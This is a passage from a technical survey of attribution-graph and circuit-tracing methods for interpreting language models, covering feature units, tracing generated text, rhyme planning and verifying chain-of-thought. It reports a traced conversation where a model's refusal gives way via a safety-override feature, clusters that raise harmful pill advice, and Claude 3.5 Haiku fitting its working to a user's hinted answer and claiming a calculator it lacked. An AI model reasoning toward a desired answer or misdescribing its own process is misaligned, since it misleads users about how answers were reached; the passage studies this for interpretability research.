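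A second case study uses a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses a request, later complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, with about 110,000 edges. The researchers then traced the strongest edges back by hand. They found a chain from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to a feature for repetitive output. With single-token features, the same search led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The first explanation is much more plausible, but no published intervention tests that chain, so its plausibility is the only evidence for it.

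The researchers tested edges in 300 other conversations of two to six turns. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, they added a fixed amount of the source feature at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target. The direction of the change almost always matched the edge, but the size matched less well, especially for turn-averaged features and longer conversations. Some mismatch was inevitable because an edge's weight depends on how active the source feature is, while the test adds the same amount for every feature.

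The nested SAE had the highest completeness and replacement scores at every conversation length, followed by the single-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one. It is therefore the best of the three for building graphs, although in pairwise comparisons the judge found that its feature lists described turns less completely than the other two SAEs' lists did. Scores rise as conversations get longer, and nobody has established why, so a higher score on a longer conversation doesn't mean that the graph explains it better.

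Training data for such SAEs should include the user's messages as well as the assistant's. SAEs trained only on assistant messages had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user messages, which would put much of the user's influence into error nodes.

### Treating everything at one token as a node

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep individual tokens but drop individual features. They study systems that search for relevant documents and add them to the model's prompt, and ask why the model can still answer wrongly when those documents contain the right answer.

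One method computes effects between transcoder features in the usual way, then adds up the effects between each pair of token states, where a token state is everything at one position in one layer. In a 32-layer model, a 1,000-token prompt has 32,000 token states, however many features are active. The graph still grows with the prompt, but nobody has to label the nodes because each is identified by its position and layer. However, an edge no longer shows what information moved, and positive and negative effects between the same two states can cancel out.

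Guo and colleagues compared the shapes of these graphs across many questions rather than reading each graph individually. They used three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. A separate language model judged which answers were correct.

Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated on a single node. More of that influence ran through the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18. The researchers found similar differences in Qwen3 8B. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper processing of the evidence.

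The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Path length and connection density can both change with the length of the prompt and of the written reasoning, and the researchers don't report controlling for either length. Harder questions could also produce both different graphs and more mistakes, even if the graph's shape has nothing to do with the mistakes.

The researchers looked more closely at 667 questions whose documents mixed useful and irrelevant passages. When the answer was correct, more influence passed among the question's tokens, particularly in the first eight layers. When it was wrong, more influence passed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. They interpret this as the model relying on text that resembles the question before it has interpreted the question itself.

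To test this, they changed the model's attention as it generated text. In early layers they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5, and in later layers they strengthened attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. This is some evidence that the pattern matters. But they had found the pattern in the same questions and don't report trying other attention changes of similar size, which might have helped as much.

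They also trained a classifier to predict from a graph whether the answer was correct. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% better than asking the model to judge its own answer, which is a weak baseline. The study doesn't compare it with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which would need no attribution graph. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the graphs are worth computing for this purpose.

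### Clustering neurons by what they read and write

Grouping nodes into supernodes keeps more detail than either kind of averaging, but people have mostly done it by hand. *ADAG*, the system that Arora and colleagues built on top of their neuron circuits, automates the grouping and the labelling.

For each neuron in a circuit, *ADAG* records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

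The system scores how similar two neurons are on each list, on a scale from −1 to 1, then sets negative scores to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If two neurons score 0.9 for the tokens they respond to but only 0.1 for their effects on the output, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposed, the result is zero. This matters because a cluster that mixed neurons for and against an answer would seem to do nothing when switched off. In tests on questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within *ADAG*'s clusters had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10–23% for standard clustering methods.

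Next, one language model writes descriptions of each cluster, and another uses each description to predict the cluster's numbers. *ADAG* keeps the description with the most accurate predictions. Arora and colleagues compared this with a human expert on eight hand-made groups of neurons. The average correlation between predicted and true numbers was:

| | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
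| Which tokens activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which outputs the group affects | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model because it uses the best of the model's 20 attempts per group, as scored on this same test. The descriptions are also scored on the prompts they were written from, so a high score doesn't show that they would be accurate on other prompts.

### Do the labels predict what clusters do?

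When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Both results fit the labels and match the circuit that people had found by hand.

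The researchers describe the circuit in Qwen3 32B as cleaner overall, despite the larger model, but one of its clusters has a misleading automatic label. The label, "Sacramento S-capitals", suggests that the cluster is irrelevant to Texas, yet switching it off reduced "Austin" to 1.0%. The researchers treat it as a general cluster for capitals, so the label was too narrow.

A harder test used a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left and can't remember which to take. Llama sometimes tells the user to take all five. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of this prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, and changed one cluster at a time while the model wrote 50 replies. With no cluster changed, 28% of replies were harmful.

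| Cluster label | Harmful replies, cluster switched off | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two results are useful. The first cluster responds to the word "pills" and the second to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice, and both strongly affect whether the prompt succeeds. The other two clusters had the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. Switching off the one named for safety eliminated the harmful replies, and switching off the one named for unsafe advice doubled them.

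*ADAG* had less success with addition. The researchers traced 10,000 sums and formed 256 clusters, many of which responded to sensible patterns such as even totals or sums near 42. But for 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single cluster didn't change the model's top answer. Several clusters probably contribute to the same answer, so the others compensate when one changes, and testing them one at a time can't reveal the combination.

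### Labelling features with new prompts

A feature's activity on one prompt often fits several labels. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "is" at the end of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could be responding to the word "is" or preparing the model to say something next. Birardi and Paulo (*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, 2026) choose between such labels by measuring the feature on other prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five short prompts that vary them. The feature is active on several small words in these prompts, most strongly on "the" just before "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)". It is also active before "Austin", which suggests that "say a capital" might be more accurate.

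Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles:

- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts is a detector for that word.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on small words such as "is" gets a "say X" label, where X is a nearby content word.
- If the activity is spread over many tokens, the feature represents a relationship.
- Most of the rest count as detectors for a broader concept.

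Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Unlike *ADAG*'s clusters, supernodes come entirely from rules that a person can check and change.

On the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, and the graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A version made by hand had 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. Both scores depend on which features the graph includes, not on how they are grouped, so the higher scores don't show that the automatic grouping is better.

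Interventions provide better evidence. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one subject, such as Indiana, and activated those for another, such as Minnesota, to see whether the model would switch to the second subject's answer. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers.

| Type of question | Pairs tested | Switched with labelled supernodes | Switched with random features |
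|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Features chosen for high influence in the graph, without regard to labels, switched only 4.2% of the state capitals, so the labels contain information that influence does not. On 49 pairs where the intended switch was to Texas, the automatic supernodes succeeded 40 times and the hand-made ones 38 times, although the hand-made ones covered only the Texas side.

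The success rates are best cases because, for each pair, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of supernodes and searched for a strength that worked. They also searched over strengths for the controls, so the gap is real, but a single attempt at a fixed strength would succeed less often.

The controls also showed that a common test, suppressing a supernode to see whether the answer disappears, gives only weak evidence for the supernode's label. In three of the four types of question, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled ones did. Redirecting the model to a specific new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

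### The work left for people

Birardi and Paulo's pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes per subject on a modest GPU, not counting the interventions, compared with the hour or two a trained reader needs. But they tuned its rules by hand on early examples and didn't measure how much the results depend on the exact thresholds. It also relies on a list of 87 English function words, which doesn't carry over cleanly to French. All four types of question require combining two facts, and nobody has tested the rules on code or dialogue.

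*ADAG* leaves different decisions to people, who have to choose the number of clusters (20, 64 or 256, depending on the task) and supply a set of related prompts. Such a set is easy to write for state capitals, but for a single strange answer at the end of a long conversation, a researcher would have to create variations that preserve the behaviour. They would also have to test the labels, as the pill example shows.

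Neither method reduces the computation needed to build the graph, because both start from single-token nodes and group them afterwards. Both have been tried only on prompts of a few sentences, where a person could have done the grouping, and not on long prompts, where grouping would help most.

### Matching the unit to the question

| Unit | A question it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
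| Turn-level feature | Which earlier message pushed the model towards this reply? | Where in the message the influence came from |
| Token state | Did the answer draw on the question or on a retrieved passage? | What information moved |
| Cluster or supernode | Which concepts led to the answer? | Differences between the features in a group |

Some questions need single-token features. Averaging features over a paragraph can't show why a model copied one date from a contract and not another in the same paragraph, because both dates belong to the same average. It can also hide whether the model noticed the word "not", because in a turn of 168 tokens, a feature active on one token contributes less than 1% of its activation to the mean. QK attribution explains why one token attended to another, so it also needs features at particular positions. Graphs that use whole sentences of a model's written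 reasoning as nodes, covered in a later section, have a similar limit.

A group could combine levels by starting with a turn-level graph and adding single-token features only where the influence is strongest. If two of 14 turns look important, the graph would need about 172,000 single-token nodes for those two and about 6,000 turn-level nodes for the other 12, instead of 1.2 million in all. The nested SAE suits this approach because one dictionary covers both levels. None of these studies tried it. If the answer depends on one word in a turn that otherwise looks unimportant, the group would miss that word because it would never expand the turn. Expanding a few low-ranked turns as well would give some idea of how often that happens.

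## Tracing text the model has generated

An attribution graph explains one prediction. To write a 500-token answer, a model makes 500 predictions, sampling a token from each and adding it to the input for the next. In the graph for the last token, the earlier tokens are fixed inputs, so the graph doesn't show why the model wrote them.

### What a graph can explain about a sampled token

Suppose a model gives "tall" a probability of 50% and "large" a probability of 30%, and the software samples "large". A graph can show which features raised the logit of "large". It can also show why "tall" had a higher logit, if the researcher traces the difference between the two, which is about 0.5. But no graph can show why "large" was sampled instead of "tall", because that depended on a random number from outside the model.

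The researcher also has to make sure that the sampled token is one of the targets. By default, *circuit-tracer* covers only the most likely tokens, so it can leave out a token that had a 1% chance. Such a token may still matter a lot, since the model continues from it.

Some questions are better answered by tracing something other than the sampled token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measure how earlier tokens influence a single logit, the whole distribution of possible next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. In the example above, it may be more useful to ask why the model was undecided than why "large" scored well.

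### How earlier computation reaches later tokens

Suppose a user asks a model to think of an animal and give clues without naming it. The model settles on an elephant and writes "It has a trunk". The choice of an elephant can now influence the next clue in two ways:

- **Through the written text.** The word "trunk" is now part of the input, and the model can infer an elephant from it.
- **Through stored activations.** Elephant features may have been active at earlier positions. Later positions can read that information through attention, even if no written word points to an elephant.

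The nodes in a graph for a word in the next clue include features at every earlier position, so the graph covers the stored activations. It doesn't show the elephant's effect on the choice of "trunk", because "trunk" is an input token in that graph and, like a word from the user, has no incoming edges. The causes of "trunk" appear only in the graph for "trunk" itself.

Only the tokens and the stored activations carry over from one prediction to the next, and the activations depend only on the tokens so far. Running the same text through the model again therefore reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. A researcher can trace an answer long after the model wrote it, provided they have the exact tokens, including any system prompt.

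### Joining the graphs

To trace a finished answer, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. Run the prompt and the answer through the model once, and record the activations and attention patterns at every position.
2. Choose which tokens to explain.
3. Trace each one from the position just before it, where the model computed its score.
4. Join two graphs wherever an input token in one is the target of the other. The "trunk" logit in the earlier graph connects to the "trunk" input in the later one.
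5. Merge any feature that appears in both graphs at the same layer and position, because it is the same node.

Multiplying edge weights across the step from a logit to the token sampled from it can badly overstate a feature's influence on later text. Suppose a feature adds 2 points to a token's logit. If the token's probability was 50%, removing the feature would reduce it to 12%, and the rest of the answer would probably change. If the probability was 99.9%, it would fall only to 99.3%, and the model would almost always write the same token. The feature's edge to the logit is equally strong in both cases, so its weight alone doesn't show how much the feature affects later text. A direct test is to suppress the feature, let the model write the rest of the answer many times, and compare the results with unmodified runs.

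### The cost of a 500-token answer

The table compares tracing every token with tracing ten. It uses the 20 minutes per graph that Yang and colleagues measured on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the reading time of about two hours per graph that Birardi and Paulo cite.

| | Every token | Ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 500 | 10 |
| Computing time on one H100 | 167 hours | 3.3 hours |
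| Reading time | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |

A larger model or a longer prompt would take more computing time, but reading is the bigger obstacle, since 1,000 hours is about half a year of full-time work.

Computing the graphs separately also repeats a lot of work. A feature's incoming edges depend only on the text up to its position, so they are the same in every graph that contains it. In the 80-layer example, a 500-token prompt with a 500-token answer has about 235,000 active features. One backward pass for each feature would provide the feature edges for all 500 graphs. Tracing the tokens separately, with a cap of 7,500 features each, would take 3.75 million passes, or 16 times as many. Ten separate graphs would take 75,000. A group that wants to trace many tokens in one answer should therefore store and reuse edges, if it has room for the complete 221 GB matrix.

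### Choosing which tokens to trace

| Tokens to trace | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain | None | Many are harmless choices between similar words |
| Branching points | Thousands of new continuations | Misses steps the model takes every time |
| The final answer | None | The model may have copied it from its own earlier text |

The run through the finished text already gives the probabilities at every position, so uncertain tokens are easy to find. But uncertainty is a poor guide to a token's importance. For example, a model may give "tall" and "large" equal probability when either would lead to the same answer.

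Branching points are positions in a text where sampling a different token would have changed the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) finds them by resampling. At each position, the method substitutes each likely alternative, has the model finish the text several times, and compares the outcomes. With three alternatives at each of 500 positions and 30 continuations per alternative, this takes 45,000 continuations. If these average 250 tokens, analysing a 500-token answer requires generating about 11 million tokens.

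*Forking Fast* (2026) makes this search about four times as efficient, without making it less accurate at finding branching points, by pooling samples from neighbouring positions. Pooling works because branching points are sparse and outcomes at neighbouring positions are usually similar. The example would still take more than 11,000 continuations.

People usually want the final answer explained. But if the model has already written "14" in its working, the graph for a final "14" may show little more than copying, so the researcher also has to trace the earlier "14". I would start with the answer, follow it back to the generated tokens it depends on, and resample only around those.

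Some behaviours, such as a refusal or a questionable recommendation, have no single token to trace back from. For these, Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour and tracing back from that. Researchers can also trace several tokens and combine the results. For instance, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected reasoning tokens to build a compact graph for each sentence. The next section covers other methods that use reasoning steps as units.

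### Passing influence through a table of tokens

Another approach uses less compute by skipping features and estimating only how much each token influenced each later one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces a version called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). Each node in its "attribution graph" is a token or sentence, whereas circuit tracing uses graphs of features.

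CAGE starts from any method that scores the influence of earlier text on a generated token. One such method replaces a piece of text with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how much the probability of the generated token falls. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated token's incoming scores sum to one. In this invented example, a model has read two prompt words, P and Q, and written three tokens:

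| | From P | From Q | From token 1 | From token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Earlier methods would explain token 3 by its direct scores from the prompt, so P would seem irrelevant. But half of token 3's influence comes from token 2, which depends mostly on token 1, which depends mostly on P. CAGE adds up the influence along all such paths. If *A* is the table, extended with rows of zeros for the prompt words, the total influence is:

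*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

This is the same sum over paths that pruning uses to rank features. It is easy to compute by taking the generated tokens in order:

- Token 1 gets 0.9 from P and 0.1 from Q.
- Token 2 gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 from P and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 from Q.
- Token 3 gets 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 from P and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59 from Q.

So P accounts for 41% of the influence on token 3, even though its direct score is zero. CAGE explains an answer of several tokens by adding up those tokens' rows. Walker and Ewetz also give a formula that, read literally, follows paths through only one intermediate token. In this example it would account for only 60% of the influence, so the matrix version is the right one to implement.

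### How well CAGE works

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, working with whole sentences. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences to which the explanation gave between half and one and a half times an equal share of the influence. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With the replacement method on the 3B Llama model, for instance, coverage rose from 0.24 to 0.42, which still left more than half of the relevant sentences outside the range.

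The paper's abstract describes the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but it comes from the coverage test. To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted prompt sentences in order of their estimated influence and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11–16%. This is consistent evidence that following influence through generated text helps, though modestly.

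The table simplifies the model in ways that can mislead. Removing negative scores hides text that made a token less likely. Making every row sum to one gives a routine full stop as much total influence as a decisive number. When the replacement method removes a prompt sentence, the stored activations at later positions also change, so the "direct" score includes some influence that passed through the generated text. CAGE can then count part of that influence again. Walker and Ewetz describe the method as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

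Other studies also support tracing back through intermediate text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) accounts for both direct and indirect influence in models that read images. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each assistant turn in a multi-turn agent conversation back to earlier turns. With two of its scoring methods, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall for the links between turns by 23–44 percentage points. It also helped a scoring method that compares only the meaning of the text, without using the model's internals, raising its recall of the original sources on one dataset from 39.8% to 76.5%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from following the chain one step at a time, and success on such tests is weak evidence that a method has captured the model's internal computation.

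### Explaining a whole answer with one score

If the question is why the model gave the whole answer, a researcher can use the log-probability of the complete text as a single target:

log *p*(answer) = Σₜ log *p*(token *t* | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

This needs no joining, because every token in the answer is part of the target. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same kind of target for spans of text, but the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.

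*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a generated answer back to words in the prompt with two forward runs and one backward pass, however many tokens the answer has. It keeps the answer fixed, replaces the prompt words of interest with end-of-sequence tokens, and measures how much the answer's log-probability changes. The backward pass then divides this change among the words. It uses the actual difference between the two runs at each operation instead of the usual gradient, so the contributions add up exactly to the measured change. A negative contribution means that the word made the answer less likely.

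On Qwen3-8B, the method scored best in a deletion test on 10 of 13 sets of tasks. It did worse than an earlier method, FlashTrace, on the three in which the model had to look up several keys.

A single score for the whole answer doesn't show how one part of it led to another. If the target is only the final number, the reasoning before it is held fixed, so the score also misses any influence the prompt had on that reasoning. The method scores words, not features, so it can identify the important parts of a prompt but not what the model did with them.

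### Retracing each contributing token

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit tracing to trace an answer back through the text the model generated. It builds an ordinary attribution graph for the final answer token and lists the tokens that contributed to it. It then does the same for each contributing token that the model generated, and repeats this until no generated tokens are left to trace. Finally, it combines all the nodes and edges into one graph.

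In one example, Qwen3-0.6B gives the answer 14. The joined graph links this answer to the numbers 30 and 28, which the model copied from the question, and to an equals sign that helped produce the digit 1. Tracing an answer like this took half an hour to three hours on an H200. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the length limits ranged from 200 to 900 tokens.

To test the graphs, Dai and colleagues kept only the tokens that GraphGhost had identified and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. It did so more often than when they kept random tokens or tokens chosen by attention. This supports GraphGhost's choice of tokens, but the comparison with attention is weak because it used attention from only the final layer. The test also doesn't show that the edges between the tokens are right.

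The joined graph for a single answer has no weights, so a token that supplied 1% of the influence looks the same as one that supplied 90%. Without weights, it is also hard to know when to stop retracing. If each retraced token added five new ones, four rounds would add 780 tokens, more than a 500-token answer contains. In practice many would overlap, but the size of the graph still depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a token as a contributor.

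Combining GraphGhost with CAGE could help researchers choose which tokens to trace. Guo and colleagues already add up the effects of transcoder features to get a score for each pair of tokens. Those scores could fill CAGE's table, and researchers could then trace only the tokens with a large share of the total influence. The combined method would still miss any effect a token had on where the model attended, because the scores come from graphs with frozen attention.

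### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a good test for these methods because a model's plan for a rhyme should influence the rhyme through both stored activations and the written text. The model has to keep the planned word available until the end of the line and write a line that leads up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated these word features, which then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and pick a rhyme only at the end.

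The researchers also made a graph for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed this part of the line to suit "habit" instead. Together, the two graphs show that the plan influenced "rabbit" directly, through stored activations, and also influenced the earlier choice of "like". The graph for "rabbit" alone would have shown "like" only as an input.

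Interventions on the plan support this account. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at each position in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. One such line, "Upon the meadow's verdant green", suits its ending well.

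Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude Haiku may not always plan, or its CLT may lack features for some of the words it planned.

### What open models plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but no need to plan. They set two conditions for an internal representation of a future word or concept:

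- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word later.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and this may cause it to output "Austin" later. This is backward planning only if the same representation also causes the model to output "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow "Texas" anyway.

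The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a simple task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected the smaller models' mistakes. These effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so the planned word seems to influence the article mainly through features for saying "a" or "an".

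Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen traced only the rhyming word, in up to 100 couplets per model. The larger models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, line-ending features made the models attend to the first line and pick up the sound they had to match.

The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of forward planning.

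To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and asked the model to complete each. With steering on, the new rhyme was about equally likely after either line. The model still produced the original rhyme after the steered line in nearly 60% of cases with steering off. The effect of steering on the rhyme therefore came mainly through stored activations, and the wording of the steered line did little to lead up to the new rhyme.

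The 14B model had some features for specific upcoming words, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night". Steering with these features in short stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word. But the effect depended on the steering strength, and such features appeared in a small minority of couplets.

These results don't contradict those for Haiku, which is a different model with a different dictionary and was tested differently. Lindsey and colleagues looked at how the line changed, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the changed line made the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen's rules for finding rhyme features also missed many, so their steering results may understate how much the Qwen models plan.

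Models can also differ in where they store a plan. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a Gemma 2 9B feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the newline after the first line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active there, and steering Llama's rhyme at the newline doesn't work. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes positions where a probe can decode the rhyme from positions where replacing the activations changes it. A researcher who traces couplets in a new model should intervene at several positions before assuming that the plan is on the newline.

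## Tracing long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. At the L0 (average number of active features per token) of Haiku's largest CLT, a 16,384-token trace has about 3.9 million active features, and storing its graph as a dense matrix would take 59 TB. Researchers therefore either trace only a few tokens in each reasoning step, or do without features and measure how whole steps affect later ones.

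Many researchers want to know whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning can be correct without being faithful, for example when a model guesses an answer and then writes a valid derivation of it.

### Working backwards from a hint

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, a problem too hard for it to calculate directly. The prompt added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave 0.8 as the cosine and reached 4. The graph for 0.8 led back to the user's 4. Haiku had used that answer and the upcoming multiplication by five to find a cosine value that would produce 4.

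Without the hint, Haiku claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku working out the square root of 64, which fits what it wrote. All three answers read like ordinary working, but their graphs were different.

The answers were very short, though, and each graph explained one number. In a trace with hundreds of steps, a researcher would first have to find the suspicious number.

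### One graph per reasoning step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, from October 2025, automates the search for wrong steps. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds an attribution graph for each step and trains a classifier to detect wrong steps from these graphs. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, rather than a reasoning model, because reasoning models search and backtrack in ways that obscure individual steps.

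CRV works as follows:

1. The model solves a problem, and software splits the solution into steps.
2. PLTs replace the MLPs. Each has 131,072 features, of which 128 are active on each token.
3. *circuit-tracer* builds a graph from the last token of each step, exploring at most 4,096 features.
4. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
5. The classifier reads a list of statistics about what is left.

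Some of the statistics are overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Others describe the nodes, including their average influence, their strongest activation and how they are spread over the layers. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as its density and the length of the shortest path from a prompt token to the output.

With 32 layers, 4,096 features are active on a single token. After 300 tokens of problem and reasoning, about 1.2 million are active, so a graph limited to 4,096 features covers at most 0.3% of them.

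The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and generated Boolean and arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators. For the generated expressions, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was right. They also discarded everything after the first mistake, because it is unclear how to judge a valid calculation based on a wrong number.

This filtering removed most of the mistakes. The model got about 9,250 of 40,000 arithmetic problems wrong, but only about 1,900 wrong steps remained in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the filtering was more likely to remove ambiguous errors, so CRV might do worse on ordinary errors.

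The table shows how often each method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Better of two probes trained on activations | 53.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% |
| Best other method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| CRV, trained on the same task | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
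| CRV, trained on one other task (best result) | 61.6% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| CRV, trained on all three tasks | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

CRV beats every alternative on all three tasks, but because mistakes are rare, it still raises many false alarms. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. At a setting that catches 95% of them, CRV would flag 114 wrong steps and about 3,700 correct ones.

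Its classifier doesn't transfer well between tasks. It gets 57.0% on GSM8K when trained on arithmetic, less than a simple score calculated from the output logits, and 44.4% when trained on Boolean expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks at once mostly solves the problem, so checking a new kind of reasoning requires labelled mistakes of that kind.

### What the error signal shows

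CRV's results are good evidence that its statistics contain information about errors, but they don't show that the graph is necessary. The strongest alternatives were scores calculated from the output logits without training. The trained probes did little better than chance, and on two of the three tasks both probes worked best on the token embeddings, which the model hasn't processed yet. The probes were probably poorly suited to detecting errors. A tougher comparison would give CRV's classifier the features active on the last token, without the edges between them.

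The graph's shape also adds little. Removing the shape statistics lowers the arithmetic score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the node statistics lowers it to 88.3%. Some node statistics still require the graph, because influence depends on edges.

Another problem is that a graph built from the last token of a step explains the model's prediction of what comes next, after any mistake in the step has already been written. When the researchers built the graph one step earlier, before the model had written the mistake, the score fell to 86.0% for arithmetic and 68.7% for Boolean expressions, and hardly changed for GSM8K. Part of the signal may therefore be the model's reaction to a mistake rather than the cause of it.

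The researchers also corrected two mistakes by changing one feature in each case. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the step's graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1, and the researchers fixed the error by strengthening a multiplication feature.

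These examples show that a graph can help identify a useful place to intervene. But a last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing "multiply" would push the model towards another operation whether or not that feature caused the mistake. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and don't report how often such corrections work.

The CRV paper also says that the method takes too much compute for routine checking. The three datasets contain about 291,000 steps. Even at ten seconds per graph, tracing them all would take about 800 GPU hours, not counting transcoder training.

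### Comparing graphs with the written reasoning

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, from May 2026, tries to detect unfaithful reasoning with fewer traced tokens. Its method, CIE-Scorer, uses the same 8B model and the transcoders from the CRV study. It processes a trace in six steps:

1. In each sentence, it discards the tokens the model was most certain about.
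2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It then measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change.
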